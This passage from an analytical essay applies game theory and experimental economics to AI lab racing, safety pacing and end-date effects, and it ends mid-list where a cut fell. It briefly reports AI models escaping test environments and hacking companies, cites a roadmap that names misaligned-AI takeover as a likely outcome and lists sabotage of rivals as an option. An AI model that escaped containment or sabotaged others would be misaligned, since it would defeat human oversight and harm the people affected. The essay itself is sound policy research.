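Resource economists have studied the same problem in lakes and aquifers that collapse if people take too much. In *Threatening thresholds?*, Diekert (2017) models users who share a freshwater reservoir. The reservoir refills every year unless their total use crosses a tipping point, after which saltwater ruins it forever.

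When everybody knows the tipping point, staying just below it can be an equilibrium, even though each user is tempted to empty the reservoir while the others hold back. Suppose that payoffs grow with the square root of consumption and that users value each period 80 percent as much as the one before. Two users can resist the temptation if they can safely use at least 8 percent of the water. Ten users need at least 29 percent, because each gets a smaller share of the safe amount and has more to gain by defecting. Emptying the reservoir at once is also always an equilibrium, since a user who expects the others to do it has no reason to hold back.

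AI developers are more likely to face a tipping point they can't locate. In Diekert's version, the users know only that their past use was safe. If they increase it and nothing happens, they learn that the new level is also safe, but not how close they are to the tipping point. Suppose that using up to 30 percent of the reservoir is known to be safe and that the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere above that.

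| Users | New level of total use | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 13% |
| 2 | 45% | 21% |
| 10 | 92% | 88% |

In these cautious equilibria, as in the fishery, a larger group of users takes more because each user bears a smaller share of the risk. They take the whole step at once, since splitting it up would delay the benefit without reducing the total risk. If the reservoir survives, they stay at the new level forever. Labs can't raise capability that quickly. Diekert finds that when the size of each step is limited, users take repeated steps but follow a more cautious plan overall.

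A higher safe level makes the users more careful because they have more to lose and less to gain. Two users who know that 43 percent is safe take no further risk. By this logic, a long record of profitable releases without a disaster should make labs more cautious. But labs could become less cautious if they treat the record as evidence that no tipping point exists. Diekert's users draw that conclusion only as far as the odds justify.

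In laboratory experiments, people have been much less careful than the best plan requires. Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2012), in *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas*, put 114 students into groups of six. In each period, every student requested tokens from a shared pool before a computer drew the pool's size at random. If the total requested exceeded the pool, nobody received anything for that period and the game ended. Otherwise the students kept their tokens and continued, for at most ten periods.

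When the pool held between 150 and 850 tokens, a group could have played safe by requesting 150 in total. Groups ended 55 percent of these games in the first period, and only one of 300 games lasted all ten periods. When the range narrowed to between 270 and 730 tokens, groups ended 46 percent of games in the first period, and seven of 270 lasted all ten. Knowing the pool's size more precisely helped, but most games still ended within two periods.

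The students knew that period ten was the last, so the experiment also bears on deadlines. With the wider range of pools, the best plan for the whole group keeps requests at 150 until the last three periods, then raises them to 206, 296 and 425. In equilibrium, self-interested players request 702 from the start and 729 at the end. The known end changes the group's best plan much more than it changes the equilibrium, because self-interested players leave little to gain by rushing. In the seven long games with the narrower range, average requests rose from 376 in the ninth period to 449 in the tenth. This fits an end-game effect, but seven games are too little data to establish one.

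### What a known date would do to the threat

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models has an end date, so the effect of one has to be inferred. Suppose two equally capable firms are pacing, with the numbers used above, and the competitive window closes on a known date. After that date, more capability brings no more profit, so both firms stop developing and continue to earn the profits their existing capabilities bring.

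If rivals take a month to notice a change of speed, none of them can respond to a sprint in the final month. A firm that sprints alone finishes half a month of progress ahead, which raises its later profits by about 2.1 percent. It also creates two months of danger, one while it sprints and one while safety research catches up.

With a hazard of 0.11 a year, those two months carry a 1.8 percent chance of losing everything, so the sprint is worth the risk. The rival reasons in the same way, and both plan to race in the last month. Because both will race then anyway, the threat of doing so can't deter either from starting a month earlier. The same reasoning moves the start of the race back, month by month, toward the present. Without an end date, pacing would have been an equilibrium at this hazard.

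With a hazard of 0.15, the two months carry a 2.5 percent risk, and sprinting is unprofitable even though nobody could punish it. The danger alone deters the firms, provided it outlasts the window and they still have profits to lose. But a firm that expects its rival to sprint should sprint too, since the rival is already creating the danger. The date makes trust more important, because a firm that guesses wrong has no time to catch up.

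Faster detection would shorten the period in which the threat is empty. If rivals noticed and responded at once, a sprint at a hazard of 0.11 would leave neither firm ahead. Each would gain 0.8 percent in profits and face a 1.8 percent risk, so neither would start one.

An end date should do less to keep firms racing in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm at the ceiling stops because its rival will copy it, and no threat of later racing is needed. But the rival must learn of the stop before the end date. If the firms reach the ceiling a month before that date and news of a stop takes two months to arrive, a firm that stops falls behind without ending the danger, so both continue.

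A random end that wiped out all later profits would again have the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the hazard is constant, this doesn't change the cutoffs for pacing. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, a random end favors racing, because the firms are less likely to reach the period when the hazard is highest.

### Firms that doubt the danger or escape its cost

Firms act on the hazard they believe they face. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the true hazard and the exact position of the safety threshold, but nobody has measured either for AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that if both sides believe the probability of doom is very low, and the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, both prefer a joint race to a joint pause. This corresponds to the racing-only region.

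A single firm that doubts the danger can be enough to cause a race. Suppose the true hazard is 0.15, and one firm knows this but the other believes it is 0.05. The skeptical firm races because it values racing at 10 and pacing at 6.7. The better-informed firm would like to pace, but at a hazard of 0.15 its best reply to a firm set on racing is to race as well. The result is the same whether the skeptic is reckless or honestly mistaken, so evidence that persuades both firms may do more for restraint than evidence that alarms only the one already worried.

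The models also assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits. If only half of disasters did so, and the rest harmed outsiders instead, firms facing a hazard of 0.15 would act as if it were 0.075. That is below the cutoff of 0.10, so they would race. Conversely, Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they took some of society's losses into account. Making labs pay for harm to outsiders would have this effect, if the labs survived the disaster and could pay.

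## The view that a lead must be used before it closes

Two equally advanced firms can hope to stop together, but a firm that is ahead must decide whether to use its lead to move faster or to do safety work. Either way, it can only estimate how long the lead will last.

### The case for speed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance. In the introduction, which the think tank CNAS (2025) reprinted, the White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Five months earlier, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

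President Trump held to this view in September 2026, after AI models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. He told reporters he was not concerned about human extinction but feared that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. When the head of Anthropic called for pacing AI development, Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, the Pentagon's AI chief calls a slowdown "unilateral disarmament".

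This argument is about power, and it would hold even if American AI were no safer than Chinese AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the argument that moving fast makes AI safer in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would leave the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, and that the difference between a lead of that length and one of one to two months would really matter. He also believed researchers could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, within months.

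Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives related advice to a hypothetical responsible developer. Until AI makes AI research more than three times as fast, the developer should scale up its systems aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparing, for example, to have AI do safety research. After that, the developer might aim for a long coordinated pause, among other outcomes.

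The argument that a careful lab should move fast for the sake of safety has three premises: somebody will build the dangerous technology soon, the rival that would otherwise get there first is less careful, and the winner can protect everyone from the systems that follow. If all three are true, a careful lab that slows down makes the world less safe. But if the third is false, the rival still launches its dangerous system a few months later, and the careful lab has only delayed the danger by winning.

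The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a responsible lab in the lead, lists ways to make the third premise true. The lab could give its rivals a method for making AI safe, stay ahead of them for good, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Rivals in a hurry would use the method only if they had to give up little to do so.

### Moving first when a disaster would hurt both sides

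Economists call this kind of race a preemption game. Each side compares acting now with waiting and letting the other act first. A company that faces an expensive, irreversible decision usually does well to wait, because it may learn something that prevents a mistake. In finance, the freedom to decide later counts as an option with its own value. David Tan asks in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* how much of that value remains when a rival may move first and a disaster would hurt both sides.

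Two players can deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. With probability π the system is safe, and its value, *V*, goes to the leader, apart from a share *S* that goes to the follower. If the system is unsafe, each player loses *D*. Only the leader pays the cost of deployment, *I*. The expected payoffs are

- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for both options, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player does better by moving first whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

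Suppose that AGI is worth 40, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing.

| Loss to each player from a disaster | Payoff from moving first | Payoff from letting the rival move first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −18 | −40 |
| 400 | −58 | −80 |

Moving first is better by 22 in both rows, although both players would be better off if nobody deployed. A player without a rival would deploy only if AGI were worth at least 62.5 in the first row and 112.5 in the second. With a rival, each player is ready to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5. Tan calls the range between the thresholds with and without a rival the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets bigger.

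The disaster cancels out of the calculation only because the model assumes, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do, that a rival will go ahead anyway. Tan defends this assumption for a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

The result changes if the rival might wait too. Suppose joint waiting would raise the chance of a safe system to 90 percent, and each player would then be equally likely to move first. With a loss of 200, joint waiting is worth −7 to each player. A player should wait if the chance that the rival will wait is above two in three. With a loss of 400, a 42 percent chance is enough, so greater danger makes restraint easier, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

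### When each side thinks the other is careless

Tan's model also covers a lab that thinks its rival takes less care. If the lab puts its own chance of deploying a safe system at 80 percent and its rival's at 60 percent, and a disaster would mean a loss of 200, then moving first avoids an extra expected loss of 40, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium in this example is so large that the lab would rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. The premium also grows with the size of the disaster, so the labs that worry most have the most reason to hurry, and a minor accident that alarmed everybody could speed up the race.

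The reasoning is sound if the lab is right about its rival and the rival would deploy. But each side can believe it is more careful than the other, and at most one is right. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part in the race this way. It is just as unclear which government is more careful. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

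A more careful lab can also lose its safety advantage by hurrying. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. A lab that would reach 80 percent after two years reaches only 55 percent after one. If it launches a year early to beat a rival whose system has a 60 percent chance of being safe, its own system is the more likely of the two to be unsafe.

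### Launching before the tests are finished

Choi and colleagues study a milder case, in which a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and is liable for at least part of the harm. Each of two firms either launches its product in the first period or tests it and decides in the second period whether to launch. In the simplest version, the tests find every fault. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm a liability payment. A firm that launches early keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

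Suppose that each product has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, an early firm keeps 70 percent of the market, and the two periods count equally. Labs build their models in similar ways, so the products tend to be safe or unsafe together. With a correlation of 0.5, both are safe about 60 percent of the time. When both are safe, going first is worth an extra 20 percent of the market, so the expected gain is about 12 percent of the market. Each firm weighs this gain against the expected loss from launching an untested product.

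| Liability for an unsafe product | Expected loss from launching early alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.05 | Both launch early |
| 3 | 0.20 | Both launch early, or both wait |
| 4 | 0.50 | Both wait |

In every row, the firms would earn more in total by waiting. In the first row, the gain from going first exceeds the loss, so each firm launches early whatever its rival does. In the middle row, neither firm would launch early alone. But if its rival launches early, the two split both the market and the loss, so a firm that joins in loses only 0.10. Choi and colleagues attribute this second kind of race to the fear of missing out.

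A race is more likely when products are more similar, because a firm with a safe product can then expect more competition later. When the products carry identical risks and the tests are poor, firms may instead wait too long in order to learn from a rival.

Higher liability stops this race, but a bigger disaster doesn't stop the race in Tan's model, because a firm that waits avoids the liability payment but not a shared disaster. Tan's remedies therefore change what the leader alone pays or gains. One is collateral that a lab forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make the lab as cautious as both players together would want, the collateral would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. The other is sharing the prize. In the example with a loss of 200, the follower would have to receive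 44 percent of AGI's value.

### A lead as a safety budget

A leader can also treat its lead as a stock of time to spend before the follower arrives. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by how much of this time political will can provide:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years.
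- **Plan C:** a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months.
- **Plan D:** there is little support, and a small team inside the company works with limited computing power.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a version of Plan C for a lab that is one to twelve months ahead. By default, the lab keeps developing until its AI could do AI research and safety research without people, then pauses. It pauses late because more capable AI can do more safety work per month. It uses most of its lead to make these systems trustworthy, but saves some because the systems will need time to build safe successors. The distillation calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if a lab follows the plan.

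Suppose a lab believes it is six months ahead, give or take three, and its safety program takes four months. If every lead from three to nine months is equally likely, the lab has a five in six chance of finishing the program before the lead closes. The chance of finishing with at least a month to spare is two in three.

Suppose an immediate launch carries a 30 percent risk of disaster, and each month of the program cuts that risk by 5 percentage points. If the rival launches first, the risk is 40 percent. Suppose also that only the first launch matters, which favors the case for speed.

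| Plan | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 30% |
| Work for three months, then launch | 15% |
| Work for four months, whatever the rival does | 15% |
| Work for up to four months, but launch just before the rival if it gets close | 10% |

The first three months of work are worth doing no matter how careless the rival is, because the lab is certain to have that time. The fourth month is worth attempting only if the rival's launch would carry less than a 40 percent risk of disaster. Even if the rival's launch were certain to cause disaster, completing the program would carry a 25 percent risk, which is lower than the risk of launching at once. Doubt about the size of a lead is therefore a reason to stop a little early or to watch the rival more closely, but a poor reason to skip the program.

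The answer changes if safety work is useless until it is complete. A program of more than seven months would then be worse than an immediate launch, because the rival would usually catch up before the work was done. The time alignment takes therefore matters as much as the length of the lead. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews Aschenbrenner's forecasts and finds that research on deceptive behavior in AI weakens the case for his optimism about safety. If the work takes years, a company's own lead is too short to complete it, and only the first two of Greenblatt's plans offer enough time.

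### How long the lead is, and whether racing shortens it

Estimates of the American lead vary by about as much as the example assumes. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, put it at six to nine months in June 2026. Three months later, Trump put it at a year. NDTV cites a tally of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026, against at least 10 to 12 from the major American labs, but these counts don't measure how capable the models are.

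Better information about rivals would help most while the lead is long. Tan argues that a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind has time to put safety first. The same openness could backfire when the leader is about to deploy, because a follower that sees this may rush out an unsafe system.

Racing can lengthen a lead if the leader's AI speeds up its own research. Choi and colleagues count this among the advantages of being first, since a lab with better internal models can build the next one faster. But a lead's length in months depends on the follower's speed, so it shrinks if both sides speed up. If both work 1.5 times as fast, a six-month lead becomes a four-month lead, even though the follower has the same amount of work to make up. The four-month safety program would then use up the whole lead, unless safety research sped up too.

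A leader may also be speeding up its follower. American labs and officials have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that they are right, releasing stronger models sooner also gives the follower better material to learn from, and a pause shortens the lead by less than the length of the pause. If half of the follower's progress came from copying and stopped when the leader stopped, a four-month pause would use up only two months of lead. The program in the example would then fit into even the shortest lead that the example allows. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* makes the same point about a follower that depends on leaked models and algorithms, and suggests that American companies might then match China's pace.

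Developers with a lead may not use it for safety. Companies have accepted some delays, but the roadmap predicts that they will develop capabilities too quickly because chief executives will push to stay ahead. The US government believes it has a lead but has asked companies to use little of it for safety. Early drafts of its June 2026 order would have required companies to share their models before release, according to The Straits Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wanted more oversight, but Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the planned order in May, as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported. The version that Trump signed provides for a voluntary government review up to 30 days before release. Trump estimates the lead at one year, so the review would take up at most a twelfth of it.

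## Do people behave differently when they know the end?

All five views make assumptions about how people respond to an approaching end. Laboratory experiments can test some of these assumptions, because an experimenter can change only what players know about the end. In most of the experiments, players who know the end date start out about as cooperative as players who don't, and then stop cooperating shortly before the date. The results conflict on whether knowing the date also reduces cooperation earlier in the game.

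### A late drop in a long game

Normann and Wallace's 80 students played in fixed pairs, ten for each kind of ending. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative. The last column is calculated from the totals in the other two.

| What the students knew | All 22 rounds | Rounds 1 to 19 | Rounds 20 to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play stops after round 22 | 42% | 44% | 27% |
| At least 22 rounds, end hidden | 51% | 49% | 67% |
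| At least 22 rounds, then a one-in-six chance of each further round | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a five-in-six chance of each further round | 61% | 62% | 55% |

Students facing a random end cooperated more on average, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. The known end did cause a significant end-game effect, with cooperation falling in the last three of 22 rounds. Because the fall was so short, it lowered the group's average by only two percentage points. With a hidden end, cooperation rose after round 15.

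The experiment was too small to show that knowing the end makes no difference earlier. Some pairs almost always cooperated and others almost never did. Among pairs that knew the end, cooperative choices ranged from 1 to 44 out of a possible 44. With that much variation and only ten pairs per group, a gap between two groups would have to reach about 35 percentage points to be statistically significant. The gap of nearly 20 points between the known end and the random ends could therefore be real.

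Students with a one-in-six chance of another round cooperated as often as those with a five-in-six chance, although in theory only the higher chance could sustain cooperation. The students apparently did not reason backward from round 22, when the difference in chances would first matter.

The published version, Normann and Wallace's *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation* (2012), again finds that the termination rule has no significant effect on average cooperation. It also reports that people cooperate more when they expect a longer game, and suggests that players may need to play the whole game several times before they reason backward from a known end. AI labs have launched many models in competition with the same rivals, but a race to a decisive milestone happens only once.

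A hidden end is the hardest kind to study because the experimenter doesn't control what players believe about it. The experiment in *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* avoided this problem by giving players private signals that kept the last round from being common knowledge, and many players cooperated.

### Short games that players repeat

The clearest evidence that a known end weakens cooperation from the start comes from *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004). In this experiment, 390 students played a series of short prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Some played games of exactly one, two or four rounds. Others played games that ended at random but had the same expected lengths, so any difference in cooperation had to come from whether the end was known or random.

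Once the students had some practice, 46 percent cooperated in the first round of the longest random-end games, compared with 35 percent in the first round of a four-round game. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35 percent in the random-end games and 11 percent in the four-round games. Players who knew they were in the last round cooperated about as rarely as players who met only once.

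The gap grew with experience. In the first game of this length, the students cooperated in 40 percent of choices with a random end and 32 percent with a known one. By the tenth game, the figures were 46 and 21 percent. This supports Normann and Wallace's suggestion that people learn backward induction by playing several games to the end.

These results are unlikely to come from people misunderstanding the odds. When Dal Bó asked people in a separate experiment how long a random-end game would last, 93 percent gave the correct expected length or a shorter one.

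Dal Bó also tested the continuation-probability condition directly, using two versions of the game with different payoffs but the same 50 percent chance of another round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if that chance is above 54 percent in the first version and above 45 percent in the second. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second. The condition therefore made some difference, but mutual cooperation was uncommon even where it could be an equilibrium.

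### Contributions to a common project

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a project that benefits everyone. Labs might similarly decide how much to spend on safety research that all of them could use.

Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, put 180 students into groups of four. Each student received five tokens per round. A student earned $1 for each token they kept, and each of the four members earned $0.50 for every token contributed. Some groups knew the game would last six rounds, and others knew it would last 11. For the rest, a die roll after each round gave the game a one-in-six chance of ending, so its expected length was six rounds.

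| Average contribution per student (out of 5 tokens) | Known end, 6 rounds | Known end, 11 rounds | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Round 4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Round 6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Round 9 | – | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Round 11 | – | 0.5 | 2.7 |

The most informative comparison is in round six, where groups that knew it was their last round contributed about half as much as groups that knew they had five more to play. The students had all played equally long by then, so the difference came from how close the end was, not from boredom or disappointment with the other players.

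Contributions over the whole game were significantly higher when the end was random. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the random end itself rather than to the game's length. The late rounds provide weaker evidence because only five of the 15 random-end groups reached round six and only three reached round 11.

Players also seem to guess at a deadline when the game has no fixed one. When the game ended at a random round, contributions dipped to 1.8 tokens in round five and then recovered. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players who expected about six rounds stopped contributing just before the end they had guessed. Labs that share a rough idea of when a breakthrough will come might do the same.

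Two older experiments that Anderson and colleagues review give more mixed results. Tan and Wei compared ten-round games with games that had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. Average contributions did not differ significantly, but when the end was known, they fell steeply in the late rounds. Lugovskyy and colleagues found no significant difference across all their games, although groups of four contributed more with a random end. Anderson and colleagues also cite a survey of prisoner's dilemma experiments in which Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that random ends generally bring more cooperation and that the effect grows as people play more.

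### When rivals can respond within a second

A known end reduces cooperation much less when players can react almost instantly. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011), 192 students played a prisoner's dilemma on touch screens, where they could change their choice about six times a second. Each student played 23 games, with a different partner each time. The known-end games lasted exactly 60 or 20 seconds, and the random-end games had the same expected lengths.

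In the long games, students cooperated 66 percent of the time when the end was known and 67 percent when it was random. In the short games, they cooperated significantly more when the end was known, 63 percent of the time compared with 52 percent.

The next table compares the start and end of play in three of the experiments. For games that ended at random, the last column gives the fourth round in Dal Bó's experiment, the sixth in Anderson and colleagues', and the final instant in Bigoni and colleagues'. Contributions are percentages of the available tokens.

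| Cooperation or contributions | Start, known end | Start, random end | Finish, known end | Finish, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó, 4 rounds | 35% | 46% | 11% | 35% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 6 rounds | 53% | 52% | 22% | 44% |
| Bigoni and colleagues, 60 seconds | 83% | 75% | 18% | 65% |
| Bigoni and colleagues, 20 seconds | 83% | 66% | 16% | 47% |

In every case, people cooperated much less at the finish when they knew when the game would end, but at the start they cooperated more in some cases and less in others. In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, pairs that had been cooperating stopped an average of 3.4 seconds before a known end. In the 60-second games, they stopped 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it in the last seven. Experience thus made players defect later, whereas in Dal Bó's short games it made defection more common.

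Reaction time is a plausible explanation. A player who defects gains only until the other responds, which may take a second. Defecting with 30 seconds left would then bring one second of higher payoff and lose 29 seconds of cooperation, so players have little reason to defect first. A short game with a random end, by contrast, has a 22 percent chance of stopping within five seconds, so players who spend the first few seconds winning a partner's trust may get nothing for it. But Bigoni and colleagues know of no theory that predicts the higher cooperation at the start of known-end games.

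For AI labs, the number of times they can respond to each other before the competition ends may therefore matter more than how many months it lasts. In a 60-second game, players could change their choices up to 375 times. Two labs making eight quarterly decisions are much closer to Dal Bó's four rounds. If outside evaluators reported changes in a lab's testing within days, the race would be more like the touch-screen game.

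*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) varied the group size in similar continuous-time games without a known end, and found that cooperation fell as the number of players rose. The payoffs from full cooperation, full defection and a lone defection stayed the same, so cooperation fell even though the condition for it to be an equilibrium did not change. Results from pairs therefore likely overstate cooperation in an industry with three or more leading developers.

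### When the damage accumulates

The experiments so far repeat the same choices and payoffs every round, but when labs use up part of a shared safety margin this year, less of it is left next year. *Environmental context and termination uncertainty in games with a dynamic public bad* (Pevnitskaya and Ryvkin, 2012) comes closest to this situation. In every round, players chose how much of an endowment to put into production, which earned them private revenue but also caused emissions. The emissions accumulated from round to round and harmed everyone.

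Whether the game had a fixed or uncertain end made no significant difference to how players behaved until the last few rounds, when players with a fixed end put their entire endowment into production. Over the whole game, players restrained themselves more than the Markov equilibrium predicts, but less than was best for the group.

The final rush resembles the last period of the fishery example, because emissions in a laboratory experiment stop mattering when the session ends. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much an AI developer would rush if it still needed its safety margin afterward.

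Experience helped players with a fixed end. When the game restarted, they produced less than they had the first time, and emissions stayed lower. The opposite happened in Dal Bó's games. One possible reason is that people have to learn how early damage hurts them later, which isn't part of a simple prisoner's dilemma. Presenting the task as an environmental problem also had a strong effect, and partly made up for a lack of experience. How a company describes safety work to its staff could matter for the same reason.

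It is also harder to sustain cooperation by threatening retaliation when the shared stock changes over time. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020), people drew on a common pool in an indefinitely repeated game. They could have reached the best joint outcome with strategies that respond to what others did earlier, but they found it difficult to cooperate even when the incentives to do so were large. The most common behavior was consistent with Markov strategies, which ignore that history. Markov strategies became less common as the gains from cooperating grew.

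Vespa's result weakens the argument that an uncertain end preserves restraint, because that argument relies on retaliation. Vespa suggests that the changing stock makes players less certain about what the others will do. If one lab runs down the safety margin, its rivals may have trouble telling whether it broke an understanding or adjusted to new circumstances.

### A date by which the work must be finished

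In all these games, the advantage from defecting stops when the game ends. A deadline can also be the time by which a group must finish its protective work. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) tested this second kind of deadline with 246 people in 41 groups of six, in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*.

Each person received 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round to a common account. If the account held at least 120 units when the game ended, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90 percent chance of losing all of it. Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. In the others, it could end after any round from the eighth or the sixth onward, depending on the group, and they knew that it lasted ten rounds on average.

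| | Known end, round 10 | Random end, from round 8 | Random end, from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 | 9 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
| Average round in which successful groups reached it | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Members of successful groups who gave exactly an equal share | 44% | 31% | 19% |

An uncertain date made people contribute earlier, but it did not make their groups more successful. The lower success rate in the last column could easily be due to chance. The dice also ended eight of those 15 games after six or seven rounds, so those groups had much less time than the average they had been told.

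The groups that knew the date finished only in the last round, and those that failed came very close. This fits the late rush in Külpmann's model of joint projects. With an uncertain date, some members gave much more than an equal share and others gave less. In successful groups, members also gave more after a round in which the others had been generous, whereas people who knew the date mostly ignored what the others did.

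The experiment suggests that not knowing when a dangerous capability will arrive could lead labs to do safety research earlier, but leave a few of them to pay for most of it. However, the result depends on participants knowing exactly how much money would prevent the loss, and no lab knows how much safety research is enough.

### An AI race with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the first of two experiments that present the choice as an AI race. In it, 338 people played online in pairs, using the race with a random end after at least five rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, while a single round paid at most 2.4 points. A winner who had always developed unsafely faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of losing everything, depending on the group.

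Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, the comparison the researchers had planned to test. From the second round on, both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. At 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later, the figure was significantly higher, at 64 percent. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict how they played.

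These results are far from the predictions of an evolutionary model of the same race. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, the model predicts 99 percent unsafe choices at a 10 percent risk, 98 percent at a 60 percent risk and 2 percent at a 90 percent risk. Real players responded only weakly to the risk, and their unsafe choices showed no sign of a sharp drop between 60 and 90 percent.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice in the main analysis. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, this would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50 to 70 percent. The pattern fits the conditionally safe strategy in Han and colleagues' model.

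Part of the effect of the rival's move may reflect differences between pairs, because two careless players will often make unsafe moves one after the other without reacting to each other. In an additional analysis that accounts for each pair's general level of caution, the effect shrinks by more than half and falls just short of statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, a player further behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players further ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

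The researchers looked for all these patterns after their planned tests found nothing, and they describe the findings as exploratory. A new experiment would have to confirm them. Even then, the results would apply only to a danger that harms the winner alone.

### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the race with seven language models and compares their first five rounds with those of 340 human players. People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent. The three Google Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time.

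Each model's play also varied much less than people's. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. The human players used all 11, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. A model can also come close to the human average without playing like a person. GPT-5.4-nano was within two percentage points of that average, yet half of its games fitted none of the common patterns.

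The rival's last move was the most important predictor of unsafe choices for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, it was the distance between the two players, and for two of the Gemini models, it was the level of risk. In races with three to five players, adding rivals did not consistently make the models more or less careful.

Some models may not have followed the game well enough for their choices to reveal a strategy. The researchers tested in detail how well a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story around the game then affected the model's play under one assignment of the letters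 but not the other, although the rules were identical.

These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for managers in simulated AI races. An experimenter using GPT-5-nano would conclude that competition leaves safety largely intact, while one using a Gemini model would conclude the opposite.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

In the two AI race experiments, the game ended at random for every player, so the results cannot show whether an announced or hidden date would have changed their choices. The experiments that compare different endings leave out features of the labs' situation, such as a prize for being ahead or a danger that both sides share. A single experiment could include these features and vary how the game ends.

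An experiment could keep the race's expected length at 9 rounds and vary only what players know. One group would know that the race ends after round 9. Another would know that the end is already fixed and equally likely to be any round from 5 to 13. This would hide the end from players, but the experimenter wouldn't have to guess what they believe about it. The last group would face the existing random end. Players would play the race several times with new partners, because Dal Bó's results suggest that much of the effect can be missed in a single game.

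Four further changes would help to separate the five views:

- **A shared danger.** Unsafe moves would use up a common safety margin, and a disaster would cost both players everything. If shared danger can stop a race, players should slow down as the margin shrinks, whatever they know about the end.
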